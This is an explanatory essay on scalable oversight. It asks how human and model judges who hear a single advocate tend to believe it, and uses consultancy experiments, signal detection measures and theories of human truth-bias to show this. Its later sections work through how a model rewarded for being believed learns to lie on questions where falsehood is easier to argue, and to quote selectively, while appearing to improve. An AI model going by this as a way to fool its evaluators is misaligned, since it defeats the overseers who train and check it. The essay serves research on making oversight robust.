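# Default credulity in human and model judges facing a single advocate

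## Judging a claim when only one party speaks

Default credulity is the tendency to believe a statement unless given a reason to doubt it. Communication researchers have studied it in people for decades, and language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) often show it too when judging whether a statement is true. It matters most when the judge, whether a person or a model, hears only from the party making the claim. This lone advocate knows more than the judge and may be arguing for something false.

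*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) includes an experiment at New York University in which a judge hears from only one expert. The expert reads a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge cannot read the story, but sees a question about it and two possible answers, and has to work out which is right by questioning the expert in writing. The expert is randomly assigned an answer to defend beforehand, so half the time the story contradicts it. The questions are hard enough that most readers given only 45 seconds with the story got them wrong, while readers with unlimited time got them right.

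In each turn the expert may write up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 characters of quotations that the software marks as verbatim. The judge replies, states a probability for each answer and chooses when to stop. The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before the penalty, a judge who stops at 80% scores about −0.32 if the favoured answer is right and about −2.32 if it is wrong, so judges who overstate their certainty can expect lower scores.

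The judge can still watch for signs that the expert is defending the wrong answer, such as dodging a direct question or failing to produce a quotation that should exist if the answer were right. But a verbatim quotation can mislead as much as a paraphrase, because the expert chooses it and 500 characters is less than 2% of the story. If a character claims to be a doctor and admits ten pages later to making it up, the expert can quote the claim accurately and leave out the admission.

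### Why AI oversight often looks like this

Much of AI training puts the evaluator in the same position. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second rates highly. When the output answers a hard question, the rater may have little to go on except an explanation written by the same model. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe a minimal version of this, which they call Propaganda. One AI makes one argument for one answer, the judge reports how probable that answer now seems, and the AI receives that probability as its reward. Michael and colleagues point out that if raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, this kind of training teaches a model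 to sound truthful whether or not it is.

How often raters will be in that position depends on the task. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks. Others are beyond the person's ability but easy to check, such as getting an oddly built robot to do a backflip. For still harder tasks, a person can't reliably check even an explained answer, because its flaw is too subtle to find unaided. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. A credulous judge hinders both of the aims that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish in this research: a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy, and a way to catch false statements once the model is in use.

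The comparison with a lone advocate has limits. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, notes that the scoring model in RLHF usually rewards more than being convincing, and that it may have learned the true answers to many questions in its own training. For example, a system that grades school arithmetic doesn't depend on the pupil's explanation. The comparison fits best where nobody on the judging side knows the answer, which are the cases scalable oversight is about.

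### Consultancy, open consultancy and debate

In the procedure researchers call consultancy, an expert, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, while a judge asks questions. The consultant and the judge can each be a person or a model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models for both roles and ran every question twice, once with the consultant assigned each answer, so the consultant argued for the right answer in exactly half the runs.

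Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, a non-expert deals with one expert they can't trust. In ordinary RLHF, a model becomes dishonest only if it happens to learn that a false but pleasing answer scores well. In consultancy, the experimenters instruct the consultant to argue for its assigned answer even when that answer is wrong. They also make the assigned answer wrong half the time, though a real model might be right far more often. That rate is the least helpful to the judge, because believing every consultant gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, whereas a consultant who always lied would reveal the right answer.

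There is also a practical reason for the even split. In a reply to Roger's post, one of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments explained that if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who always defers to it will be 90% accurate without supervising anything. With a baseline that high, differences between methods of supervision become hard to see. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary procedure called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. OpenTrust would be very accurate with mostly truthful models, even though it provides no oversight.

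The even split makes consultancy a low bar for other procedures to beat, because the judge hears only the wrong side half the time. Both Kenton and colleagues and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this. The split also leaves out real evaluators' knowledge that the system in front of them is usually right.

Roger's alternative is open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. In his version, a non-expert reads the expert's argument and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, and this rating is the expert's reward in training. After training, the expert's choice becomes the final answer. Roger hopes that an expert rewarded for being convincing will choose the truth when it is easier to argue for, even if the expert would rather deceive. A commenter on the post doubted that the truth has this advantage when nobody argues the other side, and offered to produce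 plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational.

Later experiments use the term more loosely. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that Kenton and colleagues kept the expert's choice of side but dropped the training, and they do the same in their own study. Kenton and colleagues asked the consultant model each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. Their consultant therefore defends the answer it would give anyway, while Roger's defends the answer it predicts the judge will accept. The two answers differ when a false answer is easier to argue for, which is the case an overseer would most want to know about.

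Debate adds an opponent. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. Most experiments since then have given the two sides opposite answers from the start. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their example, the debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second can answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The passport might never have come up if the advocate for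 Bali had been the only speaker.

### Measuring credulity

Calling a judge credulous requires at least two numbers. Truth accuracy, T, is the share of honest messages that the judge calls honest. Lie accuracy, L, is the share of lies that the judge calls lies. The same arithmetic works for true and false claims, including false ones that the speaker sincerely believes. The phrase "lie detection accuracy" is ambiguous because some researchers use it for L and others for the average of T and L. For that reason, *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* recommends reporting all the figures under separate names.

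Truth-bias means judging more messages honest than actually are. Levine measures it in *Deception and Deception Detection* as the share of messages that are judged honest. When half the messages are lies, this share is (T + 1 − L)/2, where T is the proportion of honest messages judged honest and L is the proportion of lies judged to be lies. Any share above 50% is then truth-bias.

None of these figures alone shows how well a judge can tell true from false. A judge who says "true" to everything gets a perfect T without detecting anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint signals, separates a judge's ability to tell messages apart from the judge's leaning towards one answer. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how this works. Each message leaves the judge with an impression of how true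 it seems. True messages seem truer on average, but impressions vary for both true and false messages, so the two bell curves of impressions overlap. The judge says "true" whenever the impression passes some cut-off.

Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the point where the curves cross. With "true" as the response counted, the formulas are:

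d' = z(T) − z(1 − L)

c = −[z(T) + z(1 − L)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The share of lies the judge believes is 1 − L. A d' of 0 means the judge believes lies as often as truths. A negative c means a lax criterion, where weak evidence is enough for the judge to answer "true", and a positive c means a strict one.

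Now take three judges, each of whom hears 100 true claims and 100 false ones.

| Judge | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | "True" verdicts | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 90 | 30 | 80% | 60% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Distrustful | 30 | 90 | 20% | 60% | 0.76 | +0.90 |
| Discerning | 90 | 60 | 65% | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

The credulous judge and the distrustful judge are each wrong 80 times out of 200, and from their accuracy nobody could tell them apart. The credulous judge accepts 70 falsehoods and turns away only 10 truths. The distrustful judge throws out 70 truths and lets 10 falsehoods through. (They tie only because half the claims are true; where most claims are honest, the credulous judge comes out well ahead.)

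Suppose a warning about liars shifts the credulous judge's figures to those of the distrustful judge. Lie accuracy triples, from 30% to 90%, and the warning would look very successful in a report that gave only that number. But the judge now rejects 60 true claims that they used to accept, and d' is unchanged. The warning has produced blanket distrust, which is a stricter criterion with no gain in sensitivity. A real remedy would produce results like the discerning judge's, who catches twice as many falsehoods as the credulous judge without rejecting any more true claims. The discerning judge still leans towards "true", so truth-bias and better discernment can coexist.

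Published values of c need careful reading because lie-detection studies often count "lie" as the response, as Gunderson and ten Brinke (2021) do in *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*. This doesn't change d', but it reverses the sign of c, so a positive value means truth-bias. In *Deceptively simple*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) also count "lie" and give the standard formula, but they describe its sign backwards.

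d' is independent of the criterion, as the table suggests, only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal widths especially doubtful. Testing these assumptions requires graded confidence ratings, not just true-or-false verdicts. Also, z is infinite at 0% and 100%. If a judge never rejects a true claim, analysts have to adjust the 100% acceptance rate (to 99%, say) before they can compute d' or c, and the size of the adjustment affects the result. A small change in d' alongside a large change in c is therefore weak evidence that a remedy has improved discernment.

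### Biases that resemble credulity

A judge can say "true" too often for reasons other than believing the speaker. One is sycophancy, or agreement with the user. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, contrasts default credulity with this strategic agreement, which models learn because raters reward it. A model is credulous if it takes a stranger's hotel review for genuine with no hint of what the user thinks, and sycophantic if it changes its verdict because the user disagrees. The two are hard to separate when the user is also the advocate.

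Measurements can also blur the difference between sycophancy and credulity. In one of Jittham's conditions, the user contradicts whatever verdict the model has just given, and Jittham measures sycophancy by the rise in "truthful" verdicts. A model that began with 70% "truthful" verdicts and gave way every time would finish at 30%, which would look like growing distrust. Jittham's other measure, the share of verdicts that the model reverses after the user's follow-up, captures sycophancy more directly.

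Automation bias depends on who is speaking. Recchia and colleagues describe it as assuming that a machine's solution is correct and paying too little attention to information against it. A judge with automation bias alone would be warier of the same argument from a human. Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes, so it can produce wrongful disbelief as easily as wrongful belief. In AI oversight it will probably tend towards belief, because evaluators may well assume that a system is competent if they are being paid to evaluate it.

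The story experiment avoids most of this when the consultant is human. The plots are fictional, so the judge starts with almost no opinion about the answer, though one may form after the first exchange and affect how the judge reads the rest. There is no machine to defer to, and because the consultant has an even chance of being wrong, the judge has no good reason to take the consultant's word. Michael and colleagues also used a language model as the consultant, which makes automation bias possible again. Recchia and colleagues told judges that the model was right most of the time, in which case deferring to it may not be a mistake.

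## Psychological theories of why people believe by default

A judge's criterion measures how readily the judge says "true" but doesn't explain why. Psychologists and communication researchers have offered four main explanations. The explanations differ on whether people start out believing or only expect honesty because they usually encounter it, which matters for any remedy.

### Truth-default theory

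Timothy Levine's *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* holds that people normally accept what they hear without considering that it might be a lie. Levine calls this passive state the truth-default. People can also return to it after questioning a statement and failing to find enough evidence against it.

The truth-default is a state of mind, whereas truth-bias is a figure that researchers calculate from verdicts. The figure may not reflect the state of mind, because asking people whether someone is lying makes them think about lying. Levine therefore expects people to be more trusting in daily life than in lie-detection experiments. Levine's favourite example, in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), is the research confederate, an assistant who poses as another participant. Real participants almost never suspect the confederate, so their accuracy at detecting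 this lie is close to zero.

Leaving the truth-default takes a trigger. Levine lists five, and allows that there may be others:

- a motive for lying that the listener can see;
- behaviour that people associate with dishonesty;
- a message that contradicts itself;
- a mismatch between the message and what the listener knows;
- a warning from a third party.

The listener becomes suspicious only if the triggers are strong enough to pass a first threshold. The listener then suspends judgement and starts looking for evidence, and concludes that the speaker is being deceptive only if that evidence passes a second threshold. If it falls short, the listener may stay suspicious or go back to believing. If it clears the speaker, the listener actively concludes that the speaker is honest. Any of this can happen long after the conversation, for instance when a document turns up.

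The criterion in signal detection theory corresponds only to the second threshold. A judge who hasn't crossed the first threshold isn't weighing anything, and accepts even a lie that would be easy to expose.

Levine thinks the benefits of believing by default outweigh the risk of being deceived. Most people are honest most of the time, and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so believing is usually correct. In *When to believe lies*, he argues that checking every statement would be an unthinkable burden. He also thinks people had less need to evolve into good lie detectors, because societies can deter lying by forbidding it and by teaching children not to do it. This defence applies to ordinary conversation but not to consultancy, where the experimenters make half the claims false.

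Levine's prediction for a judge who hears one advocate depends on whether anything has raised the possibility of deceit. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and reads the answer may never leave the truth-default. A judge in a consultancy has already left it, because the task is to work out whether the expert is defending the wrong answer. If that judge still believes too much, it is because the judge is suspicious but can't find enough evidence to cross the second threshold and reject the claim.

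### Gilbert's Spinozan account

Levine drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who makes the stronger claim, taken from Spinoza, that understanding a statement already means accepting it and that rejecting it takes a further step. Descartes thought that people could understand a statement first and decide whether to believe it afterwards. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares these views to two ways of labelling the books in a library. A Cartesian librarian tags both fiction and non-fiction, so an untagged book is one the librarian hasn't read. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work but means that a newly arrived novel looks exactly like non-fiction.

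Both systems give the same answers once the tagging is finished, so Gilbert and colleagues interrupted it. They showed students statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", supposedly translated from Hopi. Words like "twyrin" were invented, so the students couldn't judge the statements from prior knowledge. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students had to say which statements had been true.

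The interruption hardly affected how well students identified true statements. They got 55% right without the tone and 58% with it. For false statements, accuracy fell from 55% without the tone to 35% with it, and the share that students misremembered as true rose from 21% to 33%.

A habit of answering "true" when in doubt could produce the same result, and Gilbert and colleagues tried to rule this out. When students saw statements that hadn't appeared before, they called 8% of them false and only 3% true. They also took no longer to answer about interrupted statements, though being unsure might have slowed them down. The first check is weaker than it looks, because people may guess differently when they have forgotten whether a familiar statement was true than when they have never seen the statement.

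A second experiment tested whether advance warning helps. Students watched men smiling and learned, either before or after each face, whether the happiness was real. The interrupting tone reduced correct identification of false smiles from 65% to 35%, and learning the answer beforehand made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues took this to suggest that people can't easily choose to start from disbelief. But they analysed only 18 students, each of whom saw one interrupted face in each condition, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

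False information can also affect decisions, even when readers are told it is false. In some of the experiments in *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993), people read crime reports in which some statements were labeled false, then recommended prison sentences. According to the essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, readers who also had to search a moving string of digits for the number 5 recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse. Readers who didn't have to search recommended an average of 6.03 years when the false statements excused the crime and 7.03 years when they made it look worse.

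If Gilbert is right, a judge accepts each of the advocate's claims on reading it, even after a warning, and has to reject the false ones later. A long and demanding argument would leave the judge less capacity to reject them.

### Later tests of the Spinozan account

Later experiments found that Gilbert's effect depends heavily on the statements used. Gilbert's own statements, such as "a twyrin is a doctor", tell a reader almost nothing when false. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used descriptions of people. They found the effect for statements that are uninformative when false, like "this person walks barefoot to work", but not for statements like "this person is liberal", where a reader who learns that the statement is false can remember the person as conservative.

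Background knowledge also affects whether people believe by default. *You don't have to believe* (Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann) found the effect for claims that people knew little about, such as toothpaste containing sulphur, but not for claims they could reject at once, such as soft soap being edible. *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, and less often when they were implausible. Background knowledge and implausibility therefore offer little protection to a judge who hears from a lone expert and has to choose between plausible answers on an unfamiliar subject.

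A more basic objection is that Gilbert's students were guessing. If the tone makes people forget whether a statement was true, and they then tend to say "true", the scores will look Spinozan even if they never believed the statements. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019) used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. With trivia statements, distraction impaired memory for both "true" and "false" labels. With Hopi statements, the raw scores resembled Gilbert's, but after correction for guessing, distraction had impaired memory only for "true" labels. In both experiments, distracted participants guessed "true" more often.

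In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) varied what people expected. They showed 208 people advertising claims, most with a "true" or "false" badge. One group saw mostly true claims and the other mostly false ones. Both groups remembered truth and falsity about equally well. But when people had to guess which badge a claim had carried, the group that had seen mostly true claims guessed "true" about 70% of the time, compared with about 27% for the other group.

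Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, varied the answers participants could give. Participants watched silent clips of people speaking and learned whether each speaker was lying. Some clips were interrupted by a tone that participants had to respond to. Later they were asked to recall who had lied. Participants who could answer only "truth" or "lie" said "truth" for 56% of the interrupted clips and 47% of the others. For participants who could also say "unsure", the figures were 51% and 48%, excluding "unsure" answers, a difference that could easily be chance. If the interruption had left people believing the speakers, adding an "unsure" option should not have changed the result.

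The paper *Belief* defends Gilbert by arguing that people later reason from information they accepted while distracted, which is hard to explain as a guess made during a memory test. The prison sentences fit that argument. Even so, the evidence now weighs against the strong claim that nobody can understand a statement without believing it. It is still consistent with the weaker claim that distracted people with little else to go on tend to settle on "true".

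### The adaptive lie detector

*ALIED* (Street, 2015), short for Adaptive Lie Detector, explains the tendency to believe others without assuming that belief is the default. Street distinguishes information about the statement itself, such as a confession or the amount of detail, from information about the context, such as a belief that salespeople often lie. People rely on the statement when it offers good cues, but liars give few reliable signs, so people usually rely on the context instead. Since most everyday speakers are honest, the context usually leads people to answer "true".

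Truth-bias is then an informed guess, and it should reverse where people expect lies. Street gives the example of police officers, who tend to expect suspects to lie and to judge their statements deceptive. Street also cites evidence that people can lean towards disbelief as quickly and easily as towards belief, which would be surprising if they had to believe a statement before they could disbelieve it.

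The theory predicts that people rely less on context when they have good cues. In one experiment that Street describes, people who knew the speaker's incentives judged almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell to just under 80% when they could also watch the speaker's behaviour. Street acknowledges that this is awkward for the theory, because people let a poorer cue interfere with a perfect one.

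In Street's theory, what a judge believes about the setting matters a great deal. A judge who knows that half of all consultants defend the wrong answer, and who finds no useful clues in the argument, would accept about half of their claims. A judge who thinks an AI system is right nine times in ten would accept nearly everything it claims, including the falsehoods. But Street doesn't explain how people combine conflicting beliefs about the setting, such as that AI systems are usually right and that this one has a reason to mislead.

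### Epistemic vigilance

Dan Sperber and colleagues argue on evolutionary grounds in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that listeners must have some protection against being misled. If speakers could mislead them at will, listeners would do better to stop listening, and communication would break down, but people keep listening. They consider whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and they compare the content with what they already believe. This usually takes little effort, much as people walking through a crowd avoid collisions without studying everyone they pass. This kind of vigilance is compatible with trusting most people.

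Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, develops the idea in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are hard to fool about things that affect them. In his view, propaganda mostly fails unless it suits what the audience already thinks, and many false beliefs survive because they do the believer little harm. Contrary to Gilbert, he predicts that people too distracted to evaluate a message properly will fall back on their existing views and reject whatever conflicts with them.

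Street cites studies that fit this account, in which children as young as four used good information about a particular statement instead of believing or disbelieving everything. But vigilance depends on having useful evidence. *Deception detection research* recounts that some philosophers assume listeners can recognise insincerity from nervousness or a lack of eye contact. Levine argues that such cues have almost no value across many speakers.

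A judge who can't read the story has no beliefs about it to compare with the expert's claims. The judge can see that the expert is competent, but not whether the expert means well. Sperber and Mercier would expect wariness if the expert's interests clearly conflict with the judge's, but less wariness from a rater who loses nothing by accepting a wrong answer.

### A default, or a prior belief about honesty?

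All four accounts fit ordinary conversation, in which listeners mostly believe what they hear and are mostly right. Their predictions differ for a judge who expects lies or is distracted.

| Account | Nothing suggests deceit | The judge expects mostly false claims | The judge is distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | Believes without considering the matter | Becomes suspicious, but may still lean towards "true" | Probably believes more, since doubt takes effort |
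| Spinozan account | Believes at once and may reject later | Still believes at once | Fails to reject false claims |
| Adaptive lie detector | Believes if speakers in this setting are usually honest | Leans towards "false" from the start | Relies more on expectations, whichever way they point |
| Epistemic vigilance | Believes if the claim is plausible and the source seems reliable | Rejects claims without good support | Falls back on existing beliefs |

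Theorists disagree mainly about whether people believe by default at all. Gilbert and Levine think people believe a claim first and doubt it only afterward. Street thinks people have only a prior expectation about how often speakers in a given setting are honest, which they use when they lack enough evidence to judge. Sperber and Mercier also reject automatic acceptance, but they put more weight on the source and the plausibility of the claim.

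Existing findings don't settle the disagreement between Levine and Street. Levine reports that he has never seen a lie-bias in his own data, even among highly suspicious participants, while Street cites several studies that found one. Street can reply that Levine's participants were suspicious of one speaker but still believed that people in general are honest. Levine can explain the lie-bias in the studies Street cites by treating an expectation of lies as a trigger. Street objects that the list of triggers is open-ended, and if anything that leads to a verdict of deceit can count as one, Levine's theory is very hard to refute.

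A good test of Gilbert's account would distract people who already expect lies and let them answer "unsure". Gilbert would predict more "true" answers. Street would predict more "unsure" answers, or more "lie" answers if people had to choose between "true" and "lie". In a similar experiment that Street cites, suspicious participants gave 7.4% more "lie" verdicts under heavy mental load than under light load. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but Gilbert's account requires a drop in "lie" verdicts, and the experiment didn't find one.

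Levine's account is harder to test because asking people about honesty ends the truth-default he describes, so researchers would have to watch what people do instead. In one possible experiment, people would deal with sources that are honest 95%, 80% or 50% of the time, and could pay a small fee to check any claim. People who work from a prior belief should check gradually more often as honesty falls. Those in a truth-default should check almost nothing until something seems wrong, and then check a lot. Participants would need to learn the rates from experience, since announcing them would amount to a warning.

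Whether judges rely on a prior belief or a truth-default affects what a remedy can do. If they rely on a prior belief, telling them how often advocates are wrong should change their verdicts, but only by shifting their criterion, not their sensitivity. If they are in a truth-default, a warning could also make them examine evidence they would otherwise have ignored, which would raise their sensitivity if that evidence helps distinguish true claims from false ones.

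### Why a polished advocate sets off no trigger

A judge may see little reason to doubt an advocate who writes fluently, never contradicts itself and has no obvious stake in the answer. People are more likely to suspect a lie when the truth would thwart the speaker's goals, and a chatbot answering a chemistry question doesn't seem to have any. The judge can't see the reward that shaped its answers in training. Demeanour doesn't help either, because a judge reading text can't see or hear the advocate. Even face to face, Levine finds, some people lie so smoothly that almost everyone believes them, while awkward honest people arouse suspicion.

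Contradictions can make a judge suspicious, but a lone advocate controls the argument and can leave out whatever doesn't fit. Levine considers outside facts a better guide than consistency, and thinks most lies in everyday life are discovered through such evidence or a confession. But the judge needs an expert because the judge doesn't know the facts. Even checking a quotation against the story won't expose an advocate who has quoted accurately but selectively. A third party could warn the judge, but a one-sided hearing doesn't include one.

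*Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies truth-default theory to AI and opens with students who used references that an AI system had invented. An invented reference can have an author, a title and a year like a real one, so readers may not notice anything wrong until they look it up.

The other accounts also predict that the judge will believe the claim here. In Street's account, the judge finds no useful cue in the argument and relies on how reliable such systems usually are. In the vigilance account, the judge sees a competent source and knows nothing that contradicts it. In Gilbert's account, the judge has already accepted the claim and has no particular reason to reconsider.

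An honest expert's argument could look the same. The absence of triggers is therefore poor evidence of honesty, but treating polish as a sign of deceit would only make the judge distrust honest and dishonest advocates alike. To get better at telling true claims from false ones, the judge needs a test that separates them, such as a question that only an advocate for the right answer can answer well.

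## Base rates, incentives and the arithmetic of trusting a lone advocate

A judge who meets no trigger accepts nearly everything. How much harm that does depends on how many of the claims are false, and Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine published a formula for it in 2001. If p is the share of messages that are honest, T is truth accuracy and L is lie accuracy, then

accuracy = pT + (1 − p)L

The formula builds on what Levine calls the veracity effect, an idea he credits to Park. People who lean towards "true" judge honest messages more accurately than lies, so T is larger than L. The formula can be written as L + p(T − L), so a credulous judge's accuracy rises linearly with p, the proportion of messages that are honest. If a judge is equally accurate on truths and lies, the base rate makes no difference.

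Take a very credulous judge, with T = 0.95 and L = 0.10, who hears 2,000 claims in each of two settings.

| | 95% of claims honest | 50% of claims honest |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 1,805 of 1,900 | 950 of 1,000 |
| False claims accepted | 90 of 100 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 53% |
| False claims among those accepted | 5% | 49% |

Both columns describe the same judge in different settings. Even the 91% is below the 95% that somebody would score in that setting by accepting every claim unread. Of the 105 claims that the judge rejects there, 95 are true. With these values of T and L, the judge does better than blind trust only if fewer than two thirds of the claims are honest.

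*Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* predicts accuracy near 100% in settings with very little deception, and advises investigators to establish how common lying is in each setting. The prediction is sound for overall accuracy if judges believe nearly every honest speaker, but a judge can be that accurate overall and still miss nine lies in ten.

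The formula also treats T and L as fixed. People who notice that a setting is full of lies may become stricter, as Street's adaptive account predicts, which would change both. In the laboratory, the straight line has held up fairly well. Levine, Clare and colleagues found it in all three experiments in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*.

### When honesty depends on the judge

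Levine's defence of credulity works where people are honest for reasons outside the conversation, because one gullible listener hardly affects those reasons. It doesn't apply to a model that is rewarded in training when the judge believes it. Training pushes such a model towards whichever answer the judge believes more often, so the base rate of honesty, p, comes to depend on how the judge behaves.

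What matters to this advocate is the incentive for truth, the rate at which the judge believes it when it is right minus the rate when it is wrong:

incentive for truth = T − (1 − L)

For the judge in the table, the incentive to be honest is 0.95 − 0.90, or 0.05. The judge accepts only five more honest claims per hundred than false ones, and that advantage could disappear if false claims were even slightly easier to produce. The credulous and distrustful judges compared in the first section both give an incentive of 0.20, and the discerning judge gives 0.50. So a warning that turned the credulous judge into the distrustful one would not increase the incentive to be honest.

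However, a stricter criterion can sometimes raise the incentive without any gain in sensitivity. A judge who accepts everything or rejects everything gives no incentive. For a given d', under the usual equal-width bell curves, the incentive is greatest when the criterion is neutral. If the judge in the table moved to a neutral criterion, T and L would both be about 0.57, and the incentive would rise from 0.05 to about 0.14, but accuracy in the honest setting would fall from 91% to 57%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the judge's verdicts train the advocate or only filter its claims.

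An advocate can gain by lying on some questions even when, on average, it does better by telling the truth. Suppose the same judge faces 100 questions. On 80 of them, it always believes an advocate for the right answer and believes an advocate for the wrong answer 90% of the time. On the other 20, the truth is awkward to explain, so the judge believes the right answer only 75% of the time but still believes the wrong one 90% of the time. The averages are again T = 0.95 and L = 0.10, and the average incentive to tell the truth is still positive. An advocate that knows these rates and cares only about being believed will tell the truth on the 80 questions and lie on the 20. On average, the judge will accept 98 of its claims, 18 of them false. It would accept only 95 from an advocate that always told the truth, so anyone watching only the approval rate would think the dishonest advocate had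 improved.

### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues built a similar measure into their 2025 oversight benchmark and called it the agent score difference (ASD):

ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

p_true is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after the AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the AI argues for that one. The two come from separate hearings, so they needn't add up to 1. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29.

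Because the measure uses logarithms, it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which favors distrustful judges. If acceptance rates stand in for probabilities, the credulous judge from the first section (0.9 and 0.7) scores 0.25 and the distrustful judge (0.3 and 0.1) scores 1.10, although the plain incentive is 0.20 for both. A remedy that only made judges stricter could therefore look like a large success. Logarithms also become infinite when a probability is zero, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues calculated their results with Brier scores, which use squared errors. The Brier formula they print simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false), twice the plain difference, so it gives both judges the same score.

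The benchmark also includes a model of how the advocate responds. The chance that it argues for the truth is

e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β))

where β, the temperature, sets how randomly it chooses. At β = 0 it always takes the side that pays better, and at very high temperatures it picks at random. With an ASD of 0.29, the advocate argues for the truth 95% of the time at β = 0.1 and 57% of the time at β = 1. The very credulous judge gives an ASD of only 0.05, and the corresponding figures are 63% and 51%. Feeding these shares into the Park-Levine formula as p gives the accuracy the judge would end up with, which could be far from the accuracy measured on an advocate that had not yet adapted.

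Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of oversight and that debate and consultancy should not be compared on it. This overstates the problem for yes-or-no verdicts. When half the consultants defend the wrong answer, accuracy is (T + L)/2, where T is the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer and L is its accuracy when the consultant defends the wrong one. The plain incentive is twice the accuracy minus 1, so each can be calculated from the other. The objection is stronger for logarithmic scores, and strongest when the expert chooses its own side.

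The measure can also compare consultancy with a baseline in which the judge reports a probability without any advice. This judge still rewards an advocate for choosing the answer the judge already favours, so the advocate's incentive to argue for the truth depends on what the judge already knows. In a trial on school arithmetic with GPT-4o mini as the judge, consultancy gave a lower agent score difference than this baseline, which means that talking to the consultant reduced the advantage of being right. The trial used only 100 questions and a single weak judge.

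### Why open consultancy needs a trained advocate

Open consultancy, in which the expert chooses its side, seems the natural way to let p respond to the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also prefer it as a baseline because it doesn't handicap the expert by making it argue for answers it rejects. In their version, a model solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The stronger models could solve about 60% to 74% of the problems unaided. Their wrong solutions are mostly honest mistakes, so the setting tests how well the judge checks solutions more than how well it resists deception.

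An untrained expert chooses a side based on habits it learned elsewhere, and the judge has had no influence on that choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the experts in the benchmark trial, chose the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school arithmetic problems, and to all of them when told the answer. A judge that simply accepted its choice would be repeating OpenTrust, which is accurate but provides no oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that such results may not carry over to future systems, which may choose sides differently.

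When the expert is trained to be convincing, the result depends on the judge's weaknesses. In the example with 100 questions, an untrained expert that knew the answers and was honest by habit would choose correctly every time. After enough training against the judge's ratings, it would choose correctly on 80 and wrongly on the 20 where the judge finds the false answer more convincing. Assigned consultancy with the same judge would be 52.5% accurate. The trained expert's accuracy is the fairest baseline for a new procedure, because it shows how reliably this judge makes truth the winning strategy. It is also the lowest of the three on the 20 difficult questions, where the trained expert is always wrong and a judge hearing assigned consultants would still be right 42.5% of the time.

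The training has to be thorough for this to work, because an expert that hasn't yet learned which falsehoods the judge accepts will look more honest than it will be once it has. The judge must also keep rating each argument as if the side had been picked at random. If the judge learns that the expert usually chooses the truth and starts accepting everything, T becomes 1 and L becomes 0, and the reward no longer gives the expert any incentive to be honest.

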